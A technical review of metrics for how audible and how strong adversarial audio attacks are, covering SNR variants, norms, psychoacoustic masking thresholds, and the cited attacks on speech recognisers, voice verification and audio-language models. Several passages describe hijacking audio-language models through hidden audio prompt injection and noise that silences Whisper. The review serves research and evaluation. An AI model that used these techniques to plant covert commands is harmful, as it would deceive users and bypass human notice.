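# Measuring how audible and how strong adversarial audio attacks are

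## Adversarial audio and what there is to measure

An adversarial audio attack changes a recording, or adds sound to it, so that a machine-learning model produces the wrong output. A speech recogniser may output words nobody spoke, or a voice check may accept the wrong person. Listeners may notice nothing, a faint hiss or an obvious burst of noise. *SoK* (Abdullah, Warren and colleagues, 2020), a survey of attacks on voice systems, describes the aim as making a machine and a person transcribe the same audio differently. The audio that carries the attack can be music, noise, speech or silence.

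Besides whether an attack works, researchers can measure how readily a person notices it under stated listening conditions (its perceptibility) and how much sound it puts into the air at a stated place (its physical strength). Many papers report neither and instead give a figure computed from two audio files. A recurring question in the field is how much researchers can infer from such a figure about perceptibility or physical strength.

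### Samples and perturbations

Sound is a rapid variation in air pressure. A microphone turns this variation into a voltage, and a converter reads the voltage at regular intervals. Each reading is a sample, and the number of samples per second is the sampling rate. Compact discs use 44,100, and professional equipment commonly uses 48,000. Speech research often uses 16,000, which can carry frequencies up to half that, 8,000 Hz. In a 16-bit file, each sample is a whole number between −32,768 and 32,767. The ends of that range are called full scale. A signal that would exceed full scale clips, so its peaks are flattened and distorted.

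An audio file fixes a sound's waveform and its level relative to full scale, but not how loud it will be when played. The same file may be barely audible from a phone and painfully loud in a hall, so any claim about loudness also needs to specify the playback setup.

In the simplest kind of attack, the attacker starts with a recording x, the clean audio, and adds a second signal δ, the perturbation, sample by sample. The attacked audio is x + δ. If a clean sample is 5,000 and the perturbation at that point is −40, the attacked sample is 4,960. For a one-second clip at 16,000 Hz, the attacker chooses 16,000 values of δ.

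Definitions of an attack usually include a requirement about human hearing. The survey *Investigating Vulnerabilities and Defenses Against Audio-Visual Attacks* (2025) requires that people cannot distinguish the perturbed sample from the original, and Vadillo and Santana (2020), in *On the human evaluation of audio adversarial examples*, call imperceptibility a requirement. Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Speaker Recognition Systems*, instead use the formal condition ‖δ‖ < ε, where ‖δ‖ is a norm (a measure of the perturbation's size) and ε is a limit that the attacker picks. The norm is computed from the audio file without testing listeners, so an attack can satisfy this condition and still be easy to hear.

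Most measures compare the attacked audio with a reference recording, which is usually x. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, disguised their attack as the echo of a room, so they used a copy of the original with ordinary reverberation as the reference. Torp, Niyigaba and Breuer (2026), in *Concept-Based Adversarial Audio*, generated entirely new recordings, such as a slightly different gunshot or a different kitten's meow, so there is no particular clean waveform to subtract.

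### The systems under attack

Speech recognition turns sound into text. Abdullah and colleagues described the standard design of 2020, in which the system cuts audio into overlapping frames of about 20 milliseconds and computes features from each frame that are meant to approximate what is important to human hearing. A neural network then turns the features into characters, and a decoder assembles words. Because the features only roughly match human hearing, the system and a listener can process the same sound differently.

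Speaker recognition determines who is talking. Lan and colleagues divide it into identification, which picks one of several enrolled speakers, and verification, which accepts or rejects a claimed identity. Sound classifiers label noises such as sirens and gunshots. Audio-language models are the newest target. They take sound and a user's typed or spoken instructions and give open-ended answers, and some can search the web or send email.

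Attack success is how often or how far the output changes as the attacker intends, and its measure depends on the kind of system. For speech recognition, the usual measure is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words spoken. For speaker verification, it may be the share of attacked clips that the system accepts as the target speaker. Chen and colleagues, who attacked 13 audio-language models, counted how often the target response appeared word for word and how often the intended misbehaviour occurred.

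The task also affects what listeners find odd. Vadillo and Santana point out that people may find it harder to call a piece of music "unnatural" than a spoken command.

### Decibels

Nearly every measure in this field comes in decibels (dB), which express a ratio on a logarithmic scale. For two powers P₁ and P₂, with amplitudes A₁ and A₂,

difference in level = 10 log₁₀(P₁/P₂) = 20 log₁₀(A₁/A₂).

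The two forms agree because power is proportional to the square of amplitude. A difference of 20 dB is therefore a factor of 100 in power and 10 in amplitude.

| Difference in level | Power ratio | Amplitude ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 3 dB | about 2 | about 1.4 |
| 6 dB | about 4 | about 2 |
| 10 dB | 10 | about 3.2 |
| 20 dB | 100 | 10 |
| 27 dB | about 500 | about 22 |
| 40 dB | 10,000 | 100 |
| 60 dB | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

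A decibel figure means little unless the reader knows what it compares. Levels in a file are often relative to full scale (dBFS), so a peak at half of full scale is −6 dBFS. Sound pressure level compares the pressure in air with a fixed 20 micropascals. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares the power of the clean audio with that of the perturbation. At an SNR of 30 dB, the perturbation has a thousandth of the recording's power, while a sound pressure level of 30 dB is roughly that of a quiet room. Vadillo and Santana, following earlier work, compare peaks instead and subtract the clean audio's level from the perturbation's, so −40 dB marks a weaker perturbation than −30 dB.

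Decibels are logarithmic, so two machines that each produce 90 dB at a given point produce about 93 dB there together. Abdullah and colleagues give the rule that a sound needs eight times the intensity, about 9 dB more, to seem twice as loud. A sound 20 dB weaker than another has a hundredth of its power, but by that rule it still seems about a fifth as loud when heard by itself.

This is one reason small ratios can mislead. *TransferBreaker* (2026) describes perturbations held to about 1/500 of the speech's energy (an SNR of 27 dB). It concludes from automatic quality scores that the speech stays highly intelligible, but that a steady hiss may be faintly audible in the pauses between words, where no speech covers it.

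### Files and loudspeakers

An attack can reach a model by two main routes. In a digital attack, the model receives the audio file itself. In an over-the-air attack, a loudspeaker plays the sound and a microphone picks it up. *Practical Hidden Voice Attacks against Speech and Speaker Recognition Systems* (2019) tested both, calling the delivery of a .wav file "over-the-line". Lan and colleagues add the telephone network as a harder route, because the sound passes through both the air and the network's compression. The digital route can also lose information, and Torp and colleagues allow for a target that compresses, resamples or filters whatever it receives.

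Playback changes both the clean audio and the perturbation. The loudspeaker reproduces some frequencies better than others, the room adds echoes and background noise, and the microphone has its own response. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) used a soundproof studio to keep background noise down, with the microphone 0.3 metres from the loudspeaker. It still combined three loudspeakers, priced from about $50 to $300, with three recording devices.

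When the attack is played through a loudspeaker, the δ that reaches the microphone differs from the δ in the file. If the attacker plays the whole of x + δ, both parts travel the same path. If a person is speaking and the loudspeaker emits only δ, the two sounds come from different places. Their ratio at the microphone then depends on the volume setting and on the positions of the person, the loudspeaker and the microphone, so an SNR computed from files does not measure it.

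Attacks often work less well when played over the air than when fed to a system as digital files. *A Survey of Threats Against Voice Authentication and Anti-Spoofing Systems* (2025) reports one older attack on speaker recognition that succeeded 98% of the time in digital simulation and 50% of the time over the air. Success rates measured only on files therefore don't establish how well an attack would work on a smart speaker in a kitchen.

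### Four questions about one attack

The word "imperceptible" can stand for an answer to any of several questions:

- Next to the original, is any difference audible?
- Heard alone, does the audio sound tampered with?
- Can a listener make out a hidden command?
- How much sound does the attack emit?

If a listener cannot tell the attacked audio from the original, they cannot hear tampering or a hidden command under those conditions. The reverse does not hold. People may notice a difference when they compare the two recordings but hear nothing unusual in the attacked one alone, and they may hear obvious noise without recognizing any words in it.

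An experiment by Vadillo and Santana shows how much the answers can differ. They fooled a small command recogniser of the time by adding perturbations, with no second command hidden in them, to one-second spoken commands. Their 18 listeners identified the spoken command correctly about 94% of the time across clean and attacked clips together, and made fewer mistakes on the attacked ones. By that test, the attacks did not harm human understanding. But when the same listeners rated how natural each clip sounded by itself, they gave one of the top two ratings to 65.5% of clean clips and only 33% of attacked ones.

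The listeners then took an ABX test, in which a person hears two clips, A and B, and must say which one matches a third, X. Guessing would give 50% correct answers. Listeners were correct in 97.2% of trials with quiet recordings, 91.7% with medium ones and 55.6% with loud ones. Whether they noticed the perturbation therefore depended heavily on the loudness of the clean recording, which is not a property of the perturbation itself. The loud recordings had 36 trials, giving a 95% confidence interval from 38% to 72%, so listeners may have been guessing or may have heard some of the differences.

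Hidden commands need their own listening test. In *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2024), participants heard songs and attacked audio through a loudspeaker. They labelled clips from the paper's new attack "normal audio" in 13.16% of cases, "noisy audio" in 71.58% and "audio with background speech" in 15.26%. After a second hearing, they recognised only 3.68% of the commands. One could report these results as a success, because listeners rarely understood the commands, or as a failure, because they usually heard that something was wrong. Some attacks do not try to sound normal. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) includes early work that turned spoken commands into forms that people could not understand.

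Whether people can hear an emitted sound depends on its frequency as well as its power. Lan and colleagues list attacks at frequencies above 20,000 Hz, which people cannot hear but devices can pick up. Such an attack could put a good deal of energy into a room without anyone hearing it, while a much weaker sound at speech frequencies might be obvious at night.

### How the threat picks the question

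Chen and colleagues describe how AI agents that retrieve media from web pages and messages can process hostile audio without the user's awareness. If nobody plays the file, it makes no sound, so its physical strength is zero and its perceptibility has no bearing on the harm. The attack then depends on whether the perturbation survives any compression or resampling on the way to the model. Audibility matters only if someone plays the clip, perhaps a moderator checking it afterwards. That person will usually not have the original, so the relevant test is whether the clip sounds tampered with on its own. A well-known song is an exception, since many listeners remember it well enough to compare.

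Chen and colleagues hold attacks to a stricter standard because their main threat assumes the user is present: the audio must be perceptually indistinguishable from its benign counterpart. That is a cautious choice for an attack that claims stealth, though it is stricter than many real situations require.

In *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025), an HP Chromebook played adversarial noise along with four-second speech samples, and an iPhone 15 stood in for an innocent user's device. The recordings went to Qwen2-Audio, an audio-language model from 2024. People in a room where a loudspeaker plays such noise have no clean version to compare it with, so an ABX test of the files over headphones would test a comparison they can't make. The relevant measures are whether they notice a strange noise, whether they can make out a command in it if it contains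 one, and how strong it is where they sit and at the microphone.

### Strength is not success

As a control in the Chromebook experiment, uniform noise of similar magnitude disturbed the model's output much less than the adversarial noise did. *Hearing the Unspoken* (Xie, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) measured the same contrast on Wav2Vec 2.0, a speech recogniser from 2020, with every perturbation held to an SNR of 20 dB. White noise at that level left the word error rate within 0.2% of its clean value. An adversarial perturbation crafted from the preceding speech and a language model's guess at the words to come raised the rate from 2.05% to 35.63%. A single fixed perturbation applied to every recording in the test raised it to 17.37%.

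The result of an attack depends on the target as much as on the sound, so measuring δ alone would not predict it. When Xie and colleagues took perturbations made for other recognisers and tested them on Whisper-small, which has a different design, the error rate stayed within about 1.5 percentage points of its clean value of 4%.

Vadillo and Santana found that, for a given perturbation and model, the share of misclassified clips rose as they scaled the perturbation up. If a paper reports a success rate without the perturbation's strength, readers can't tell how much the attacker had to amplify it.

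## Norms, energy and signal-to-noise ratio

Most papers calculate a perturbation's strength from the samples of the clean and attacked files. The calculations differ mainly in whether they use the largest sample or all of them, and whether they compare the result with the clean audio.

As an example, a ten-second recording of speech with pauses between the sentences, sampled at 16,000 Hz, has N = 160,000 samples. The samples are written as fractions of full scale, and the largest is 0.5. Their root mean square (RMS) is 0.1. The RMS is the square root of the average of the squared samples, and it gives a typical size for samples that swing above and below zero. An attacker adds a steady hiss with an RMS of 0.001 and a peak of 0.003.

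### Norms, energy and power

The maximum norm is the size of the largest single change:

‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|.

The hiss has a norm of 0.003 when samples are written as fractions. Many papers use 16-bit integers instead, and on that scale the same norm is about 98. A reader who mixes up the two scales will be wrong by a factor of 32,768.

*WaveGuard* (2021), a paper on defending speech recognisers, started its test attacks from a maximum norm of 500 on the 16-bit scale, which it called "fairly perceptible". It cites earlier attacks that aimed for imperceptible perturbations with limits of 400 and 100. A limit of 400 is only 2 dB below 500, so the limit alone gives little reason to think that people couldn't hear those perturbations. It doesn't prove that they could, because two perturbations with the same maximum can sound quite different.

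Vadillo and Santana describe an older attack that changed only the eight lowest bits of some 16-bit samples, so no sample moved by more than 255. They object that such a limit does not guarantee that a perturbation is hard to hear. Earlier work on hiding copyright marks in music supports their objection. In *Attacks on Copyright Marking Systems*, Petitcolas, Anderson and Kuhn (1998) noted that randomising the lowest bit of an 8-bit recording adds noise people can hear in quiet music and in pauses in speech. That bit is worth 256 on the 16-bit scale, almost the same as the attack's limit.

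The other basic measures use every sample:

- Total energy: E(δ) = Σ δᵢ²
- Euclidean norm: ‖δ‖₂ = √E(δ)
- Mean power: P(δ) = E(δ)/N

The RMS is the square root of the mean power. For the hiss, the energy is 160,000 × 0.001² = 0.16, the Euclidean norm is 0.4 and the mean power is 0.000001. For the speech, the energy is 1,600, the Euclidean norm is 40 and the mean power is 0.01. None of these is a physical quantity in joules or watts, because the file does not fix the playback volume. The energy also depends on the sampling rate. Converting the file to 48,000 Hz triples the number of samples and roughly triples the energy, although the sound is the same.

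Energy grows with duration because each extra second adds more squares, which are never negative. If the hiss ran for 20 seconds instead of 10, its energy would double to 0.32 and its Euclidean norm would rise to 0.57. Its power would stay the same, because power is the average of the squares and the second 10 seconds are like the first.

A limit on the Euclidean norm is stricter for long files than for short ones. Vadillo and Santana kept their perturbations to a Euclidean norm of 0.1 on one-second clips. If the samples are fractions of full scale, that allows an RMS of about 0.0008. The same limit on a ten-second file would allow only 0.00025, which is 10 dB less. Without the clip length and sampling rate, readers can't tell from a Euclidean norm how strong the perturbation was at any moment.

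### The ratio and its variants

The signal-to-noise ratio divides the power of the clean audio by that of the perturbation:

SNR = 10 log₁₀(P(x)/P(δ)) = 10 log₁₀(Σ xᵢ² / Σ δᵢ²).

The second form works because both files have the same number of samples, so N cancels. In the example, 0.01 divided by 0.000001 is 10,000, so the SNR is 40 dB.

Papers sometimes convert the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) to a percentage, which can make a perturbation look smaller than it is. *SirenAttack* (Du, Ji and colleagues, 2019) reported an average SNR of 18.72 dB against the speech recogniser DeepSpeech and described it as less than 2% distortion. That is correct for power, but the perturbation has 1.3% of the recording's power and about 12% of its amplitude.

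Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Audio Adversarial Examples*, used the largest samples instead of the power. They defined the level of a signal from its peak and subtracted:

dBₓ(δ) = 20 log₁₀(max |δᵢ|) − 20 log₁₀(max |xᵢ|).

This gives −44.4 dB in the example, and a more negative figure means a weaker perturbation. Their attacks on DeepSpeech averaged −31 dB, which they compared to the difference between background noise in a quiet room and a person talking. The middle 95% of attacks ranged from −45 to −15 dB, so the largest change in those attacks was between 0.6% and 18% of the recording's peak. They conceded that the metric "may not be a perfect measure of distortion" but held that a small enough perturbation would be imperceptible.

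The size of the peak difference (44.4 dB) exceeds the SNR (40 dB) because speech is spikier than hiss. The speech peaks at five times its RMS and the hiss at three times, and a ratio of five to three is 4.4 dB. Converting between the two measures requires knowing these peak-to-RMS ratios. The peak difference also depends on a single sample of the clean recording. If the speaker bumped the microphone once and produced a full-scale sample, the peak difference would fall to −50.5 dB, while the SNR would hardly change and the hiss would be just as audible everywhere else.

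Carlini and Wagner minimised the perturbation's energy while keeping the peak difference under a limit, because minimising the peak directly often failed to converge. A paper may therefore report a different measure from the one its attack minimised.

Other papers vary the formula. Vadillo and Santana also compared the average absolute sample of the perturbation with that of the recording. Peak SNR replaces the clean audio's power with the square of the largest sample. For the hiss, which has an ordinary SNR of 40 dB, peak SNR is 54 dB using the recording's own peak, or 60 dB using full scale. A paper on vocal masks, *Audio Adversarial Examples* (2021), which shares its main title with Carlini and Wagner's, prints a formula that divides the intensity of the attacked audio by that of the original. That formula gives 0.0004 dB for the hiss and would give a value near zero for any weak perturbation.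 However, the paper says its values are negative because the distortion is quieter than the original, which fits a ratio of perturbation to original instead, so it is unclear which quantity its figures represent.

### Pauses

The SNR of a whole file mostly reflects its loud parts, because they supply nearly all the energy of the clean audio. Suppose that seven of the ten seconds are speech and three are pauses with only faint background noise, at an RMS of 0.0005.

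| Part of the file | RMS of clean audio | RMS of hiss | SNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole file | 0.1 | 0.001 | 40 dB |
| Speech, 7 s | 0.12 | 0.001 | 41.6 dB |
| Pauses, 3 s | 0.0005 | 0.001 | −6 dB |

In the pauses, the hiss has four times the power of the background noise, but a listener may still not hear it. If the speech plays at 60 dB SPL, the hiss is at about 20 dB SPL, and the noise of a quiet room may mask it. On headphones at a higher volume, a listener could well notice it each time the speaker stops.

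Segmental SNR is meant to give the quiet parts more weight. It is calculated by cutting the file into short frames, usually of 10 to 30 milliseconds, computing an SNR for each and averaging the results in decibels. If seven-tenths of the frames are at 41.6 dB and the rest at −6 dB, the segmental SNR is about 27 dB. A frame of digital silence would have an SNR of minus infinity, so many programs limit each frame's SNR to a range, often −10 to 35 dB, which lowers the result in this example to about 23 dB. Two papers can therefore report different segmental SNRs for identical audio, and readers need the frame length and limits to compare them. The average also doesn't reveal the −6 dB frames, where a listener is most likely to notice the attack. Reporting the lowest frame SNRs as well would show them.

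Vadillo and Santana treated the continuous stretch holding about 95% of each one-second command's energy as voice and the rest as background. Over whole clips, the average peak difference was below −40 dB for every kind of command, and roughly nine in ten clips were below −32 dB, a level that earlier papers had accepted. In the background parts, however, the difference in average level was above −32 dB for the great majority of clips and above −20 dB for about half. Consistent with the background measurements, participants in their listening study could usually tell the attacked clips from the originals unless the recording was loud.

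*TransferBreaker* shows the same problem at a limit in current use. Its attacks had to keep the SNR at 27 dB or more, which the paper enforces through the maximum norm:

‖δ‖∞ ≤ √(P(x)/10^2.7).

If no sample of the perturbation exceeds about 4.5% of the speech's RMS, the perturbation's RMS can't exceed that limit either, so the SNR can't fall below 27 dB. For speech with an RMS of 0.1, the limit is about 0.0045. Attacks within this limit raised the average word error rate of undefended recognisers from 16.4% to 92.6%.

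The paper then scored about four hours of attacked Polish speech. The speech scored 0.97 on STOI, an automatic estimate of intelligibility with a maximum of 1, and 3.0 on PESQ, an automatic estimate of quality with a maximum of about 4.5. The perturbation's energy varied little from frame to frame, with a standard deviation about 5% of the mean, and the paper attributes the loss of quality mainly to noise between words. A perturbation can be audible even at an SNR of 27 dB. In the ten-second example, hiss at that limit would reach −19 dB in the pauses, which fits the paper's warning about faintly audible hiss.

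Du and colleagues kept the perturbation out of the pauses by adding noise only where software detected speech. The average SNR rose from 18.72 to 20.01 dB on one set of recordings and from 16.54 to 18.34 dB on another. In an example they plotted, pauses made up nearly a third of the recording, and removing a third of a steady perturbation raises the SNR by only 1.8 dB. Removing all the noise from the pauses, where people are most likely to hear it, therefore improves the whole-file SNR no more than turning the entire perturbation down by a barely noticeable amount.

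### Short bursts

Averaging over a whole file also makes short sounds look weak. Suppose the hiss lasts 0.64 seconds, in the middle of a sentence, with the same RMS of 0.001 while it is on. If the speech around it has an RMS of 0.1, the SNR over the burst's own length is 40 dB. Over the whole ten seconds it is 52 dB, because the same energy is spread over almost 16 times as many samples:

10 log₁₀(0.64/10) ≈ −12 dB.

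Measured over a one-minute file, the burst would appear nearly 20 dB weaker than when measured over its own length. An attacker could therefore improve the reported SNR by choosing a longer recording, without changing how the burst sounds.

The length of 0.64 seconds comes from real attacks that play a short noise before speech to make Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, output nothing. Wong and Shen (2025), in *Whisper Smarter, not Harder*, tested them on two of the smallest versions of Whisper. With the maximum norm at 0.005, 12 dB below the recommended 0.02, the noise still produced empty transcripts for 95% of recordings on one version and 80% on the other. They also found that the noise could be as short as about 0.4 seconds, which lowers its energy by another 2 dB if the amplitude stays the same.

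Wong and Shen stated the strength as a maximum norm and a length, which is more informative than an SNR for this kind of attack because the noise comes before the speech, where there is no clean audio to compare it with. Filling the gap with zeros would give an SNR of minus infinity over the noise and a finite value over the whole file that depends on how long the person speaks. The norm and the length don't depend on the speech, and together they cap the energy. They don't show whether the noise sounds like a click, a hiss or a scrap of voice.

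### Scale-invariant SNR

If someone merely doubles the volume of a recording, the ordinary formula treats the extra volume as a perturbation as strong as the recording itself and gives an SNR of 0 dB. Scale-invariant SNR removes this effect. Writing y for the attacked audio, one first finds the multiple of the clean audio that fits it best:

α = Σ yᵢxᵢ / Σ xᵢ².

Then αx counts as the signal and whatever is left over counts as noise:

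SI-SNR = 10 log₁₀(Σ(αxᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − αxᵢ)²).

Programs usually subtract each recording's average before computing scale-invariant SNR. A pure change of volume leaves no residual, so its scale-invariant SNR is infinite. For the ten-second example the result is about 40 dB, as before, because the hiss is almost uncorrelated with the speech.

*SOUNDBREAK* (Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) uses this version to measure attacks on models that answer questions about videos. The attacks change only the soundtrack. After adding the perturbation, the researchers rescaled the mixture so that its largest sample was at full scale, and the ordinary formula would have counted that change of volume against the attack.

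Across seven attacks, the scale-invariant SNR was very low, ranging from −11.48 to 0.56 dB. The most successful attack on the model VideoLLaMA2 changed 96% of the answers that had been correct on a set of video questions, at −6.23 dB. An attack aimed only at the model's audio encoder changed 89%, at −1.77 dB. The attack with the lowest SNR, −11.48 dB, was the least successful on that set and changed 10%.

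At −1.77 dB the leftover sound has one and a half times the power of the original soundtrack, and at −6.23 dB it has more than four times. Hussain and colleagues nonetheless presented the −1.77 dB attack as low in perceptual distortion, partly because of a score from a learned model that compares pictures of the sound. The SNR does not support that description, since it is nearly 29 dB below the limit in *TransferBreaker*, and a second sound as strong as the soundtrack would normally be obvious. The maximum norm does not support it either, since they tested limits from 0.3 to 1.0, where 1.0 is full scale.

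The added sound may still not arouse suspicion. Hussain and colleagues started their perturbations from a recording of ringing bells by default, and they found that these sounded more natural when played alone than perturbations started from random noise. A viewer might take audible bells for part of the video, so the attack could be inconspicuous in some videos without being hard to hear. An SNR can't establish either property.

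### The 20 dB rule

Du and colleagues stated, without giving a reference, that according to the International Federation of the Phonographic Industry (IFPI), noise is imperceptible only if the SNR is at least 20 dB. They argued that their own attacks did not need to meet this threshold as long as the noise did not affect what people perceived.

The number resembles a 20 dB figure in a request for proposals that the IFPI issued in the 1990s, when record companies wanted a way to hide identifying marks in music. According to Petitcolas and colleagues, the request required the hidden channel to carry 20 bits per second at a signal-to-noise level of 20 dB or more. A separate requirement, that the mark should not affect the recording's sound quality, had no decibel figure. *Weaknesses of copyright marking systems* (Petitcolas and Anderson, 1998) gives the same list, with the same 20 dB condition.

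This evidence suggests that 20 dB was a condition for testing how much data a watermark could carry, and that someone later mistook it for a threshold of hearing. Neither list supports the rule as Du and colleagues put it, or describes a listening test that would justify the number. Another IFPI document might contain the rule in that form.

In another work on watermarks, *Audio Watermarking Quality Evaluation* (2004), Garay Acevedo wrote that one could expect perceptible noise even at an SNR of 35 dB, though he added that the tolerable amount depends on the recording and the application. A perturbation at 35 dB has about a thirtieth of the power of one at 20 dB. He took the 35 dB figure from earlier literature and did not test it on listeners, so it is no firmer than 20 dB as a universal threshold. It does show that watermarking researchers, whose field seems to be the source of the 20 dB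 rule, did not agree that 20 dB was enough.

At an SNR of 20 dB, the hiss in the ten-second example would have an RMS of 0.01, 26 dB above the background noise in the pauses. Researchers can still use 20 dB to compare attacks at equal strength, as Xie and colleagues did in 2026, though any other fixed SNR would work as well.

### Uses and omissions

These measures take only a few operations per sample to compute. They are also reproducible, since anyone who applies the same formula to the same two files gets the same answer, which is not true of a panel of listeners. They work well as constraints too. A program can enforce a limit on the maximum norm by cutting back any sample of the perturbation that exceeds it, and can reach a chosen SNR by multiplying the whole perturbation by one number. Defenders can then repeat a test at several strengths. The defence in *TransferBreaker*, for example,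 was trained on attacks at 22 dB and remained effective in tests from 17 to 37 dB, a hundredfold range in power.

None of the formulas takes frequency into account. Adding 0.001 to every sample gives the same perturbation energy and SNR as the hiss in the example, but a constant offset makes no sound apart from a possible click at the start and end. A steady whistle at 3,000 Hz with an RMS of 0.001 also has an SNR of 40 dB, and it might be easier to hear than the hiss during a pause.

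The formulas can also overstate how audible a change is, because they compare the recordings sample by sample. If a 1,000 Hz tone starts half a millisecond late, its peaks line up with the original's troughs and the SNR is −6 dB, although it sounds like the same tone. Petitcolas and colleagues made similar timing changes to real recordings to try to destroy hidden marks. They cut the audio into chunks of 500 samples and randomly dropped or repeated one sample in each. After filtering, the change was almost imperceptible, even in classical music. Yet each dropped or repeated sample shifts everything after it, so subtracting the original from the result can leave a large difference.

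Garay Acevedo recommended SNR for comparing watermarks but acknowledged that it correlates poorly with human hearing, and he wanted a separate assessment of the noise people perceive. In *Watermarking schemes evaluation*, Petitcolas ranked evidence that a watermark is imperceptible on four levels, with peak SNR at the lowest, metrics based on models of perception above it, and assessment by a large panel of people under strict conditions at the highest.

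## Masking thresholds from models of hearing

Unlike norms and SNR, models of hearing set a separate audibility limit for each moment and frequency. Engineers developed them to compress music. In *Perceptual Coding of Digital Audio*, Painter and Spanias trace that work to the demand for high-quality sound at low bit rates. An MP3 encoder uses such a model to find where it can store a recording less precisely without listeners noticing. Researchers on adversarial audio use much the same calculation to keep a perturbation below this limit, where people are unlikely to hear it, or to measure how far it exceeds the limit.

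### Hearing in quiet and masking

The threshold of hearing is the lowest sound pressure level (SPL) at which a person can detect a tone when nothing else is playing. A common approximation, with the frequency f in kilohertz, is

T_q(f) = 3.64 f^(−0.8) − 6.5 exp(−0.6(f − 3.3)²) + 0.001 f⁴.

This gives about 23 dB at 100 Hz, 3 dB at 1,000 Hz, −5 dB at 3,300 Hz and 66 dB at 16,000 Hz. A negative level means a pressure below the 20-micropascal reference. *Absolute Threshold of Hearing*, part of a textbook on audio coding, describes the curve as representative of a young listener with acute hearing.

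Other sounds raise the threshold. In simultaneous masking, which many papers call frequency masking, a louder sound (the masker) hides weaker sounds at nearby frequencies. A 1,000 Hz tone easily hides a much weaker tone at 990 Hz but does little to hide one at 5,000 Hz. Masking depends on how far apart the sounds are on the ear's frequency scale. Researchers divide the main range of hearing into 24 critical bands, each one Bark wide. Near 1,000 Hz a Bark covers about 160 Hz, and at high frequencies it covers much more.

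In temporal masking, a loud sound can hide a weaker one at the same frequency but a different time. *Dompteur* (Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues, 2021) explains that hearing needs up to a few hundred milliseconds to recover from a loud sound, so a weaker sound that follows may go unnoticed. A loud sound can also hide a weaker one that comes just before it, though this effect is much smaller.

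### Calculating the threshold

*Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Qin, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) describes a version of the MP3-style calculation in full. The program first cuts the recording into overlapping windows and computes the spectrum of each. Each window is 2,048 samples long, and a new one starts every 512 samples. At a sampling rate of 16,000 Hz, that makes each window 128 milliseconds long, with a new one every 32 milliseconds. Each spectrum has 1,025 frequency bins about 8 Hz apart. One bin in one window is a cell, and a ten-second recording has about 300,000 cells.

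The program then converts each cell to a level in dB SPL. If s is the value of the spectrum in the cell and N is the window length, the level is

P = 10 log₁₀ |s/N|² + C.

Qin and colleagues chose the constant C so that the loudest bin of the clean audio was 96 dB, and added the same C to the perturbation. The audio file doesn't determine C, so 96 dB is an assumption about playback volume.

Next, the program identifies maskers in the clean audio. A masker must be a peak in the spectrum, exceed the threshold of hearing and be the strongest component within half a Bark. Noise-like sounds mask more strongly than tones, but Qin and colleagues treated every masker as a tone so that they would underestimate the threshold rather than overestimate it.

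Each masker raises the threshold around it. For a masker with a level of M dB at a position of z Bark, the threshold d Bark away is

T = M − 6.025 − 0.275z − 27d at lower frequencies, and

T = M − 6.025 − 0.275z − (27 − 0.37 max(M − 40, 0))d at higher ones.

A 60 dB masker at 1,000 Hz (8.5 Bark) produces a masking threshold of about 52 dB at its own frequency. The threshold is 25 dB one Bark lower, near 850 Hz, and 32 dB one Bark higher, near 1,170 Hz. Masking therefore reaches further up the frequency scale than down, and it reaches further up as the masker gets louder.

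Finally, the program adds the contributions of all the maskers and the threshold of hearing as powers:

θ = 10 log₁₀(10^(T_q/10) + Σ 10^(T/10)).

Two maskers that each give 32 dB in a cell would together give 35 dB. With only one masker, the total stays at 32 dB, because the threshold of hearing is about 3 dB at that frequency and adds almost nothing. A silent pause has no maskers, so the threshold of hearing is the only limit.

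### Excess over the threshold

The excess in a cell is the level of the perturbation minus the masking threshold, P_δ − θ. If the perturbation reaches 38 dB in the cell near 1,170 Hz, where the threshold is 32 dB, the excess is 6 dB. The perturbation then has about four times the maximum power predicted to stay hidden. Some researchers subtract a safety offset from the threshold. An offset of 12 dB lowers the limit in this cell to 20 dB, which the perturbation exceeds by 18 dB. Its amplitude would have to fall to about an eighth of its current value to meet that limit.

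To describe a whole file with one number, papers often average the excess over all K cells and count any cell below the threshold as zero:

mean excess = (1/K) Σ max(P_δ − θ, 0).

Qin and colleagues tried to minimise this average while still fooling the recogniser. *E2E-VGuard* (2025), which adds perturbations to voice recordings to protect them from cloning, uses the same average with simultaneous masking only.

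The mean excess over the threshold can hide differences that a listener would notice. A perturbation that is 30 dB over the threshold in 1% of cells and below it elsewhere has a mean excess of 0.3 dB, the same as one that is 0.3 dB over in every cell. The first might be an obvious crackle, while the second would differ very little from a perturbation that is inaudible by the model's estimate. Reporting the largest excess and the share of cells over the threshold would distinguish the two.

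Papers also differ in the sign they use for the difference between the perturbation and the threshold. *Are Modern Speech Enhancement Systems Vulnerable to Adversarial Attacks?* (Makarov, Schönherr and Gerkmann, 2025) subtracts the perturbation from the threshold, so a positive value means the perturbation is below the threshold.

### The first masked attacks

In *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018), Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues used MP3-style thresholds to hide commands from people while Kaldi, a speech recogniser then popular with researchers, transcribed them. They set the loudest cell to 95 dB. The attack did not work reliably within the thresholds, so they let the perturbation exceed them by a tolerance, λ.

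Lowering the tolerance from 40 dB to zero cut the mean excess on speech from 6.5 to 3.1 dB, compared with 10.1 dB for attacks that ignored the thresholds. (With the sign printed in the paper's formula, positive values would mean that the changes were below the threshold. The paper interprets them as excess, which fits the way the results change.) The attack also became much less reliable, with Kaldi's word error rate against the hidden command rising from 11% to 138%. The excess stayed above zero even with no tolerance. The method scaled down changes near the threshold without forbidding them, and a change in one bin also affects its neighbours.

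The settings ranked differently by SNR. Among successful attacks, SNR was highest, at 21.8 dB, when the tolerance was 20 dB, and fell to 19.4 dB with no tolerance. A perturbation can be stronger overall yet exceed the thresholds by less if more of it coincides with loud parts of the recording.

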